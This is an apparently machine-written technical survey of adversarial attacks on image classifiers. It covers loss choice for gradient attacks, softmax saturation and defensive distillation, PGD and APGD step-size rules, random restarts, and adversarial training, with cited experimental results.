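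Later remedies either repair the collapse or try to prevent it. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) dropped the random start and switched to multi-step training for a few batches whenever the model began to collapse. Robustness recovered each time, while the ordinary random-start method failed permanently after about 15,000 batches. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* replaces the random start with an already adversarial one, which keeps the training examples effective for longer.

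*Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) found that plain FGSM without a random start did not collapse with a step of only 4/255, which again fits the explanation based on length. The paper's method keeps a random start and a moderate step, averages the model's weights during training, and adds a Lipschitz penalty, which discourages sharp changes in output from slight changes in input.

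## Choosing the loss whose gradient is followed

An attacker can follow the gradient of any function of the model's outputs. The attacks described so far use cross-entropy, the model's training loss, but raising it does not always change the predicted label.

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports a failure of this loss. Its cross-entropy attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 255/255, which let it change an image into any other. One model still classified some images correctly, even after extensive tuning of the attack. No model can be robust to that budget, so the attack had failed, and the experimenters changed the loss.

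### How a confident model hides its gradient

Multiply every logit of the toy model by 100. The largest logit stays the largest at every point, so all the predictions stay the same and the model is exactly as easy to fool. At (0.6, 0.4) the logits are now 220, 180 and 0. The probability of class B is about e^(−40), or 4.2 × 10^(−18), and the exact gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

g ≈ p_B(∇z_B − ∇z_A) = 4.2 × 10^(−18) × (−200, 200) ≈ (−8.5, 8.5) × 10^(−16)

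The gradient is tiny, but its signs are correct. FGSM uses only the signs, so it would still work if the arithmetic were exact.

Deep learning mostly runs in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits. At that precision p_A rounds to exactly 1. A common way to compute the gradient is

g = (p_A − 1)∇z_A + p_B∇z_B + p_C∇z_C

The first term is now zero. The last term is also zero because p_C is too small to store. That leaves 4.2 × 10^(−18) × (100, 300), whose signs are (+, +). An ℓ∞ step in that direction raises x1 and x2 by the same ε. The logits of A and B both rise by 400ε, so the margin stays at 40 for any step size.

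Writing the gradient as a sum of p_i(∇z_i − ∇z_y) over the wrong classes would have kept the right signs, because this formula doesn't subtract 1 from the correct class's probability after it has rounded to 1. In single precision, the formula with that subtraction fails when the correct logit leads by about 17. Beyond a lead of about 103, the wrong classes' probabilities round to zero, and both formulas give a zero gradient.

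Croce and Hein found this failure in a published CIFAR-10 model. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD with cross-entropy had almost no effect. When they divided the logits by a constant before the softmax, which doesn't change any prediction, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

### Losses built from logits

A more general remedy is to leave out the softmax. The margin loss, which researchers often call the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner, is the margin with its sign reversed:

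L_margin = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

In the toy model it equals −0.4 and its gradient is (−2, 2). After the rescaling these become −40 and (−200, 200), so an ℓ∞ attack takes the same step as before.

Carlini and Wagner's targeted version, which the attacker minimises, is

f(x + δ) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ )

The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target's logit must exceed the largest other logit before the attacker stops trying to widen the gap. A tie is enough when κ = 0. Setting κ = 20 requires a gap of 20, which makes the misclassification more confident but usually requires a larger perturbation.

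The margin loss still grows and shrinks with the logits, and Croce and Hein warn that extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides the scale out:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

Here z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits, so the loss needs at least three classes. In the toy model, DLR is −0.4/2.2 = −0.18 before the rescaling and −40/220 = −0.18 after it, and its gradient stays at (−0.66, 0.99). DLR lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified input and is positive only if the input is misclassified.

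Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, using APGD, their version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR, so cross-entropy made the models look about five points more robust than the other two losses did. On individual models, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. For models trained against ℓ2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference.

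### Carlini and Wagner's seven objectives

Carlini and Wagner had earlier compared seven objectives for targeted attacks. Each attack minimised ‖δ‖ + c·f(x + δ), where f measures how far the model is from predicting the target, and the constant c weights f relative to the size of the change, ‖δ‖. For each of 1,000 attacks, they searched for the best c in 20 rounds, with 10,000 optimisation steps per round.

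They combined each objective with three ways of keeping the pixels between 0 and 1. Projection clips the pixels after every step, which can work poorly with optimisers that use momentum. Clipping inside the objective lets the stored values exceed the limits and clips them only when computing f. The derivative of f with respect to a value beyond the limits is then zero, so the value can get stuck there. The third way is a change of variables, x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1), which gives a valid image for every w.

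The table gives the average ℓ2 size of successful perturbations on MNIST for randomly chosen targets, with the success rate in brackets.

| Objective | Change of variables | Clipping inside the objective | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| Largest other probability minus p_t | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| Smoothed version of the row above | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
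| Shortfall of p_t below 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| A logarithm of p_t | 3.58 (100%) | 4.20 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) |
| Largest other logit minus z_t | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| Smoothed version of the row above | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

Of the seven objectives Carlini and Wagner compared, three that are built from probabilities often found no adversarial example. Against the hardest target, with the change of variables, they succeeded only 17% to 24% of the time. Cross-entropy always succeeded, so these figures don't quite support Carlini and Wagner's claim that it is the worst of the seven, but its perturbations were about 25% larger than those of the logit margin (4.35 against 3.47). With the logit margin, how the pixel limits were enforced mattered less, though clipping inside the objective gave the largest perturbations.

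They explain this by tracing the target's logit and probability from the original image to the adversarial one. The logit changes almost linearly, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. The gradient there is tiny, and the attack can't move away from the original image unless c is large enough to compensate. Further along, the gradient grows quickly, and the same c then pushes the image toward the target with little limit on the size of the change. For the loss that measures how far the target's probability falls below 0.5, the best c was about a million on average.

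Carlini and Wagner also apply this argument to cross-entropy, where it is less convincing. The gradient of −log p_t is Σ p_i∇z_i − ∇z_t. When the model assigns nearly all the probability to the correct label y, this is close to ∇z_y − ∇z_t, which is not small. In the toy model with its logits multiplied by 100, the gradient for target C is (300, 100). A targeted attack can therefore avoid the saturation that stops an untargeted one, provided the program computes the loss directly from the logits. If the program first computes p_t and rounds it to zero, it cannot recover this gradient.

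### Defensive distillation

Softmax saturation made defensive distillation, a defense that Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, look successful. On MNIST, the success rate of their attack fell from 91% to 0.5% as they raised a setting called the temperature from 1 to 100.

The temperature T divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher T gives less extreme probabilities. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature and relabels the training images with that network's output probabilities. A picture of a 7 might then be labeled "80% seven, 20% one". The defender trains a second network of the same shape on these labels at the same temperature, then sets T back to 1 for use. The softer labels were meant to reduce overfitting and so remove the blind spots that attackers exploit.

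Setting T back to 1 after training disables the gradient. During training, the second network has to give confident answers even though its logits are divided by T, so it learns to produce logits about T times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. Without the division, the softmax gives almost exactly 1 for the predicted class and, in 32-bit arithmetic, usually 0 for the rest, and the gradient also rounds to zero.

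The optimisation attack of Szegedy and colleagues stopped making progress for this reason, as did the attack in Papernot's own evaluation, which picked pixels by differentiating the softmax output. A version that used the logits also failed, but for a different reason. It gave a change in the logit of a class with little chance of being predicted as much weight as a change in the leading class's logit, and larger logits made this flaw worse.

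Carlini and Wagner found that the optimisation attack worked again with their logit objective, and that dividing the logits by T would also fix the attack. The division did not make FGSM work, and they say they can't explain why.

Carlini and Wagner's own attacks, which use the logit margin, succeeded on every image under the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This success rate alone proves little, because the attacks look for the smallest change that works and have no fixed budget, so the sizes of the changes are better evidence. For random targets, the distilled networks needed larger changes than the ordinary ones. The average ℓ2 perturbation rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST, about 25%, and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, about 80%. But when Carlini and Wagner varied the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST, its correlation with the size of the perturbation was −0.05. Raising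 the temperature had made the earlier attacks fail more often without moving the adversarial examples further away.

They also broke the defense without using its gradients, by making adversarial examples on an undefended MNIST model and transferring them to the defended one. A larger κ helps because a firmly misclassified image is more likely to fool a second model. Nearly all the examples transferred between two ordinary models at κ = 20, but this took κ = 40 against a distilled model.

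### Does rounding error explain the rest?

Cross-entropy also overstates the robustness of models whose logits are far too small to saturate. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, attribute part of this to floating-point arithmetic as well. They calculate that the gradient vanishes when the gap between the two largest logits exceeds 16.64 in half precision, 103.28 in single precision or 744.44 in double precision. They argue that smaller rounding errors still distort the gradient below those limits.

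They tested this by rescaling the logits at every step so that the gap always had a chosen value. The attack was strongest when the gap was about 1 and weaker on either side. Their loss, MIFPE, is therefore cross-entropy on rescaled logits:

L = cross-entropy(z/Δ, y), with Δ = z_π1 − z_π2 treated as a constant

In the toy model Δ is 0.4, so the rescaled logits are 5.5, 4.5 and 0. Multiplying the original logits by 100 raises Δ to 40 and leaves the rescaled logits unchanged. Unlike the margin loss and DLR, this loss lets every class influence the gradient.

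The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of four CIFAR-10 models, each named after its training method. Each attack took 100 steps, while the lowest known accuracies come from combinations of attacks with at least 4,900 steps.

| Model | Unaltered images | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.06 | 39.77 |
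| Hypersphere embedding | 85.14 | 61.43 | 55.35 | 56.21 | 53.85 | 53.74 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.22 | 53.08 |
| Fast adversarial training | 83.34 | 45.75 | 45.81 | 46.89 | 43.57 | 43.21 |

The first row is the saturated model from Croce and Hein's experiment. Cross-entropy made it look almost twice as robust as it was, and DLR, although unaffected by scale, did five points worse than the plain margin. In the last row, cross-entropy beat both DLR and the plain margin. MIFPE gave the lowest accuracy of the four losses in every row, but it is not always this close to the best known result. On one MNIST model it reduced accuracy to 86.57%, while the lowest known figure was 82.93%.

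The results are good, but rounding error is a doubtful explanation for them once the gradient no longer vanishes. Double precision keeps about sixteen digits instead of seven, so it should have helped if rounding errors were weakening the attack. Yu and Xu found that it only raised the gap at which the gradient vanished, and otherwise left the measured robustness nearly unchanged. They conclude that higher precision is not worth the extra computation, but the result also counts against rounding as the cause.

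A simpler explanation is that rescaling changes how much each wrong class contributes to the gradient. When the gap is large, the runner-up dominates, and the gradient points the same way as that of the margin loss. When the gap is close to zero, every wrong class contributes equally, including those the attack cannot reach. A gap of 1 is a compromise between these. This explanation also fits another of Yu and Xu's experiments, in which the attack became stronger as they let more logits contribute to the gradient.

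In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) replace the fixed gap of 1 with a gap recalculated at every step to minimise an upper bound on the rounding error. The gain over MIFPE was never more than 0.2 points. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy fell from 65.96% to 65.95%, and on two ImageNet models the new loss did slightly worse than MIFPE. If rounding error mattered much at this stage, a method designed to minimise it should have gained more.

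### A higher loss with the right answer

Even with exact arithmetic, cross-entropy can be higher for a perturbation that fails than for one that succeeds. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten classes. One perturbation lowered the correct label's probability to 30.25%, for a loss of 1.196, but the attack failed because the rest was spread over the other classes, the largest of which had 20.24%. Another fooled the model with a lower loss of 1.057, leaving the correct label at 34.74% but giving a single wrong class 57.45%.

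Liu and colleagues call the first kind of result a "high-loss non-adversarial example". They estimate that 1.5% to 3% of images are of this kind, meaning that PGD fails on them and another attack succeeds with a lower loss. For one CIFAR-10 model, an attack with the margin loss succeeded on 190 images that PGD missed, although PGD had reached a loss 0.105 higher on average. But on another model, the margin-loss attack succeeded on 1.57% of images that PGD missed, while PGD succeeded on 1.84% that the margin-loss attack missed.

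Average loss is also an unreliable substitute for accuracy. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares two adversarially trained models whose average loss under PGD differed by only 0.052 at ε = 0.1, but whose robust accuracies were almost 60 percentage points apart at ε = 0.2. The evidence is weaker because the two gaps were measured at different budgets, but it is still a good reason to report accuracy rather than loss.

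Liu and colleagues' own attack, SDM, changes its loss during the attack. It first lowers the correct label's probability. In later stages it widens the difference between the largest wrong probability and the correct one, while lowering the second-largest probability, then the third, and so on. Against four defenses on CIFAR-10, with one network design and 500 steps, it fooled the model on 54.30% of images on average, about 5 points more than PGD. The margin loss averaged 52.47% in the same tests, so most of that gain comes from replacing cross-entropy.

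A step of SDM takes about as much computation as a step of PGD, but users have to choose the number of cycles, stages and steps by trial and error, which Liu and colleagues name as its main limitation. In their table, APGD did slightly better than SDM on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 16/255 and above, although they claim that SDM was the strongest attack at every budget. SDM's losses also use softmax probabilities, so on a model with very large logits they would saturate as cross-entropy does.

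### Aiming at several classes

Another way to handle scattered probability is to choose one wrong class and keep it as the target. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) tested this with Square Attack, which changes the image at random and keeps the changes that raise the loss. The attack fooled an image classifier on 85.0% of images with cross-entropy and 98.7% with the margin loss. Fixing a target class early in the search raised the success rate with cross-entropy to 98.0%. Square Attack computes no gradients, so gradient errors can't explain the difference. Fixing a target didn't help with the margin loss, which already uses the highest-scoring wrong class at every step.

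An attack can fail by following the highest-scoring wrong class when another class is within reach. Suppose that class B trails the correct class by 0.5, but a perturbation within the budget can reduce that gap by only 0.4. Class C trails by 1.0, and its gap can be reduced by 1.2. An untargeted attack on the margin starts towards B, because B has the smaller gap, and may end up 0.1 short. An attack aimed at C from the start succeeds. Since the reachable class isn't known in advance, the safest method is to target several classes in turn and count the attack as successful if any attempt works.

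Croce and Hein use nine targets per image, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class. For this they adapt their loss:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

The denominator has to change because the target might have the third-largest logit. With the old denominator, the loss for a correctly classified input would then be constant at −1, so its gradient would be zero.

Attacking several target classes takes several times as much computation as one untargeted run. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), Al-Najjar and Jelasity try to get the same result from a single run by switching losses. Their simplest version computes APGD's first gradient from cross-entropy and then uses DLR. An extended version adds a few early steps that push the image away from its tenth most likely class. The table shows robust accuracy (%)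 for one network design on four datasets. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have more classes than CIFAR-10, and SVHN consists of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | DLR | Cross-entropy, then DLR | Extended version | Several targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28 | 68.23 | 67.67 | 67.44 | 67.29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06 | 39.59 | 39.00 | 38.94 | 38.81 |
| SVHN | 68.27 | 66.21 | 65.11 | 64.72 | 64.02 |
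| Tiny ImageNet | 37.43 | 32.52 | 31.44 | 31.40 | 31.28 |

The extended version took 275 seconds on CIFAR-10, the same as an ordinary untargeted run, while the targeted runs took 1,938 seconds. On the other datasets, the targeted runs took five to seven times as long. Switching in the opposite order, from DLR to cross-entropy, produced a weaker attack than DLR alone on all four datasets.

The extended version seems like a good tradeoff for training or quick checks. It is less useful as an addition to a thorough evaluation, because running it alongside the targeted attacks lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.04 points on these four models. The targeted attacks had already succeeded on nearly every image where it did.

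## Taking many small steps inside a fixed budget

Even with a well-chosen loss, one long step can end in the wrong place, because a gradient describes the loss only near the point where the attacker computed it. An example with a single input is enough to show this. Let δ lie between −1 and 1, and let the loss be

L(δ) = δ − 2δ²

The example loss, δ − 2δ², can be negative, unlike cross-entropy, but only its shape matters here. Its gradient is 1 − 4δ, which is 1 at δ = 0, so FGSM with ε = 1 moves to δ = 1. The loss there is −1, which is worse for the attacker than the starting loss of 0. The highest loss in the allowed range is 0.125, at δ = 0.25.

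Suppose the attacker instead takes steps of 0.1 and recomputes the gradient after each one. The first three steps lead to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.3 the gradient is −0.2, so the next step goes back to 0.2, where the gradient is positive. The attack then alternates between 0.2 and 0.3, which both have a loss of 0.12, for as long as it runs. Halving the step to 0.05 takes it from either point to the maximum at 0.25.

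### The algorithm

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, applies this idea to all the inputs at once. (It climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be more accurate, but the name has stuck.) A typical version runs as follows:

1. Choose a random perturbation δ within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient g at x + δ.
3. Add a step of size α to δ. The step is α · sign(g) for an ℓ∞ budget and α · g/‖g‖2 for an ℓ2 budget.
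4. If δ is now over budget, replace it with the nearest perturbation that is not. This is the projection.
5. Clip x + δ to the valid range of pixel values.
6. Stop if the model misclassifies x + δ. Otherwise go back to step 2, until the allotted number of steps runs out.
7. If the attack has failed, start again from a new random perturbation.

Step 3 normalises the gradient, so the step length doesn't depend on the gradient's size, which can differ by many orders of magnitude between models that make the same predictions.

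The projection depends on the norm. For ℓ∞ it treats each coordinate separately, and for ℓ2 it shrinks the whole vector:

ℓ∞: δ_i becomes min(ε, max(−ε, δ_i))

ℓ2: δ becomes δ · min(1, ε/‖δ‖2)

If δ = (0.03, −0.04) and the budget is 0.02, the ℓ∞ projection gives (0.02, −0.02), which points in a slightly different direction. The ℓ2 norm of δ is 0.05, so the ℓ2 projection multiplies both coordinates by 0.4, giving (0.012, −0.016) without changing the direction.

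Clipping to the valid pixel range never increases the size of a perturbation, because the original pixels are already in that range. Clipping works best after every step. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) applies PGD to the image encoder of vision-language models. Its pseudocode projects δ at every step but clips the pixels only once, at the end, so some of its gradients may come from images with pixel values outside the valid range.

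The same pseudocode shows why a random start can be essential. Its loss is the squared difference between the encoder's outputs for the altered and the original image. At δ = 0 the loss is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero, and an attack that started there would never change the image.

Most of the procedure comes from the basic iterative method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. The method starts at the original image instead of a random point and changes each pixel by one intensity level out of 255 per step. After every step it clips the result to both the budget and the pixel range. The number of steps is the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε measured in intensity levels, so a budget of 8 gets 10 steps. Mądry and colleagues added the random start and the restarts.

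On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues found that the basic iterative method fooled Inception v3 more often than FGSM for budgets below 48/255, and with much finer changes. Above that budget, the iterative method stopped improving. FGSM reduced accuracy to almost zero at a budget of 128/255, but it also made the images unrecognisable to people.

### How long the steps should be, and how many

A pixel can move by at most the step size times the number of steps, and this total has to be large enough to reach the edge of the budget. The table compares some common settings, in the units each experiment used.

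| Attack | Budget | Step size | Steps | Total movement as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | 8 | 1 | 10 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues' training on MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33 |
| Mądry and colleagues' training on CIFAR-10 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Mądry and colleagues' testing on CIFAR-10 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5 |

If the attack starts from the original image and the gradient's sign never changes, a total step length equal to the budget is enough. A random start may put a pixel at the wrong end of its allowed range, and crossing that range takes a total of twice the budget. Any change of direction increases the total needed.

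*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) shows that PGD can be weaker than FGSM when its steps add up to too little movement. An earlier paper by the same group had found PGD weaker on tabular cybersecurity data, and reviewers objected that PGD, as a refinement of FGSM, should not do worse. The follow-up tested different step sizes and found PGD weakest at 0.01, the largest budget divided by the number of steps. PGD overtook FGSM only at step sizes of 0.05 or more.

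The paper attributes the problem to the projection and says it is specific to normalised tabular data. A simpler explanation is that a step of ε divided by the number of steps allows no change of direction, which would be just as true of images. The paper's recommendation to use this step size, set separately for each budget, is therefore odd, because it gives steps no longer than those in the weakest setting tested.

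The advantage of very short steps is that the loss hardly ever falls along the way. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, describe the limiting case, a continuous path they call projected gradient flow. Inside the budget, the path follows the gradient. At the surface of an ℓ2 ball, it drops the part of the gradient that points outwards and slides along the surface. It stops where the gradient points straight out, because moving along the surface would no longer raise the loss.

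Under an ℓ∞ budget, the allowed set is a cube. Once a pixel reaches its limit, the path's formula no longer uses its gradient and keeps the pixel there, even if the gradient later points back into the cube. PGD's projection lets the pixel move back inside.

In practice, adding more steps of a fixed size soon stops improving the attack. Croce and Hein ran 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum on four robust models, using seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss levelled off at a suboptimal value for every step size, so a high step count is poor evidence that an attack was strong.

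Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) reached a similar view in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. They tested the popular recipe of signed steps of about ε/10 on the cross-entropy loss across many models and four datasets over a year, and report that it was never the best choice. They usually start with the margin loss and Adam, an optimiser that uses running averages of past gradients to set each coordinate's step. Their step size starts at 0.1 and drops tenfold halfway through the attack and again at three quarters. They found Adam less sensitive to the step size than signed steps, though signed steps sometimes worked better, for example on models with saturating activations such as the sigmoid.

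### Momentum and steps that halve themselves

Momentum carries part of the previous movement into the next one. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the movements reinforce each other, and if it keeps reversing, they partly cancel. (Momentum can also help adversarial examples transfer to other models, which is a separate use.) In Croce and Hein's APGD, three quarters of each update comes from the new gradient step and one quarter from the previous movement:

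x_(k+1) = P[ x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_(k−1)) ]

Here P is the projection, including the pixel limits, and z is the point that an ordinary PGD step would have reached.

In the one-input example, with steps of 0.1, the first three movements are the same as before and lead to 0.3. The new step then contributes −0.075 and the previous movement +0.025, so the attack lands on 0.25, which happens to be the maximum. The gradient there is zero, but a quarter of the last movement carries the attack on to 0.2375, and it keeps oscillating around the maximum. Momentum dampens this oscillation, but the attack needs a shorter step to stop it completely.

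APGD therefore shortens the step when the attack stops making progress. It starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range, and reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. With 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one it halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
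- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles that satisfy the first. For example, if the loss repeatedly rises for three steps and then drops back to where it started on the fourth, 75% of the steps raise the loss but the attack makes no net progress.

Whenever APGD halves the step, it returns to the best point found so far. The oscillation between 0.2 and 0.3 would trigger the first condition because the two points have equal loss. APGD would then return to 0.2, halve the step to 0.05 and reach 0.25.

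The long early steps explore the allowed set, and the short late ones refine the best result. With more steps in total, the exploration lasts longer, so the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher. The number of steps is the only setting to choose.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on the 43 models they also used to compare losses. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with their DLR loss. Most of the exceptions were models with masked gradients, where PGD did best with extremely long steps.

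APGD's average gain over PGD was modest. The version of PGD that performed best most often used momentum and steps of ε/4, and it left average robust accuracy 0.84 points higher than APGD did with cross-entropy and 1.94 points higher with DLR. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR made a difference of more than five points, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step rule. The step rule is still useful because evaluators no longer have to tune the step size for every model and can't overstate robustness by tuning it badly.

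### Why restarts help

The loss in the one-input example has a single peak, so the attack reaches it from any starting point. Many losses have more than one peak. Gowal and colleagues give a case with one input, three classes and linear logits. The margin loss is the larger of two straight lines, which form a V with a peak at each end of the allowed range. Only one peak is high enough to change the label. An attack climbs whichever side it starts on, so a random start succeeds half the time in this example.

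If one run succeeds with probability q, R independent runs all fail with probability (1 − q)^R. In this example q = 0.5, so at least one of two runs succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. Aiming at each wrong class in turn always works here, because each run then maximizes a single linear function. Gowal and colleagues prove that the same holds for any linear model with a convex set of allowed perturbations.

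They also tried a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Two runs of ordinary PGD succeeded on 96.16% of the inputs that had an adversarial example. The rate fell to 92.39% when only one wrong class was within reach. Robust models tend to have only one wrong class within reach, so random restarts are least reliable on the models where careful testing matters most.

Restarts also help on real networks. On Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST model, adding 19 restarts to a 40-step attack lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. A single run of 100 steps lowered it to 91.8%, and 20 runs of 100 steps lowered it to 89.3%. When computation is limited, Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning the optimiser, loss and step size on a single run, then using the rest of the computation for restarts.

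### Is PGD the strongest gradient attack?

If PGD reaches very different losses from different starting points, an evaluator can never be confident of having found the highest loss. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets, continuing until the loss levelled off. For each example, the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

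The attacks found different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set and lay in directions nearly at right angles to each other. Between two maxima the loss dipped, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some of the perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so FGSM could not have found them.

This led Mądry and colleagues to conjecture that no attack using only the loss's input gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD does. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, with "first-order" meaning that it uses gradients but no higher derivatives. If they are right, a model that resists PGD also resists every other first-order attack. They compared this to cryptography, which protects only against attackers with limited computing power.

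The experiment can't rule out rare, isolated maxima, as the paper acknowledges. Every run used PGD, so the agreement between runs shows that PGD is consistent, but a different gradient method might still do better.

They published their two robust models and invited others to attack them, which is a better test. The table shows the models' accuracy (%) under several attacks.

| Attack | MNIST model | CIFAR-10 model |
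|---|---|---|
| PGD, as first published (2017) | 89.3 | 45.8 |
| PGD with a tuned optimiser and step size (2019) | 88.21 | not given |
| PGD aimed at each wrong class in turn (2019) | 88.36 | 44.03 |
| PGD with output-diversified starts (2020) | 88.13 | 44.00 |
| AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks (2020) | 88.50 | 44.04 |

The second and third rows come from Gowal and colleagues, and the last row comes from Croce and Hein. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) is the source of the fourth, and its method chooses starting points that spread out the model's outputs instead of the input pixels. Croce and Hein list higher original figures, 89.62% and 47.04%. Using either set of figures, three years of better attacks lowered the accuracy by only about one to three points.

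For these two models, the conjecture has held up well. The improvements also took a lot of computation. On MNIST, the tuned attack used 1.8 million steps per image to gain about a point, and the attack with diversified starts used a million. On CIFAR-10, the attack with diversified starts used about a fiftieth as much computation as the class-by-class attack.

On MNIST, however, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered the accuracy to 88.56%, while both versions of APGD in Croce and Hein's ensemble lowered it only to 90.57%. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, which covers only attacks that use gradients, but it shows that gradients were a poor guide to this model at an ordinary budget of steps.

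The model's first layer may explain this. Mądry and colleagues found that it used only 3 of its 32 filters, each of which scaled the image and set values below a threshold to zero. Small changes to a pixel below the threshold have no effect, so its gradient is zero, even if a larger change within the budget would raise the pixel above it.

The conjecture is much less reliable as a general rule for judging robustness, because it concerns how high a given loss can go, not which loss to use. One CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's tests had 89.48% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0.00% under APGD with the targeted DLR loss, although both attacks use only gradients.

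### Training against PGD

In adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues use PGD for the inner maximisation of their min-max formula, running it on each batch of training images before updating the weights. Seven PGD steps add seven gradient computations to each weight update. They use no restarts in training because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results (accuracy in per cent) for a budget of 8/255 and two sizes of network.

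| Network | Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 92.7 | 27.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Standard | FGSM | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4 | 51.7 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| Ten times wider | Ordinary | 95.2 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Ten times wider | FGSM | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ten times wider | PGD | 87.3 | 56.1 | 50.0 | 45.8 |

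Training on FGSM examples again produced label leaking, and it gave no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD examples made networks robust but lowered their accuracy on unaltered inputs, though by less for the wider network. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the PGD-trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the paper.

These figures are now dated, since later models are much more robust on CIFAR-10, but researchers still use the method. For example, *SORA* (2026), a paper on more efficient adversarial training, trains with 2-step and 10-step PGD from random starts.

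Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs enough capacity, meaning enough adjustable weights, to learn from training against PGD. Separating small cubes around the training images takes a more complicated boundary than separating the images themselves. Very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every input, although ordinary training had worked for them.

### Does the theory justify the training step?

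The weight update treats the adversarial example as fixed, even though a change in the weights also changes which perturbation is the worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, says when this is legitimate. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss for one image:

φ(θ) = max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

The theorem requires the set of allowed perturbations to be compact, which a norm ball is. The loss must also be differentiable in θ for every δ, with a gradient that varies continuously. If a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

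∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

So the trainer can find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and differentiate as usual. If several perturbations tie for the maximum, φ may have no gradient. The theorem then gives only the rate at which φ changes when the weights move in a direction h:

φ′(θ; h) = the largest value of h · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y) among the tied perturbations

From this, Mądry and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that a step against the gradient at any one of the tied perturbations lowers φ. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises φ, no matter how small the step is.

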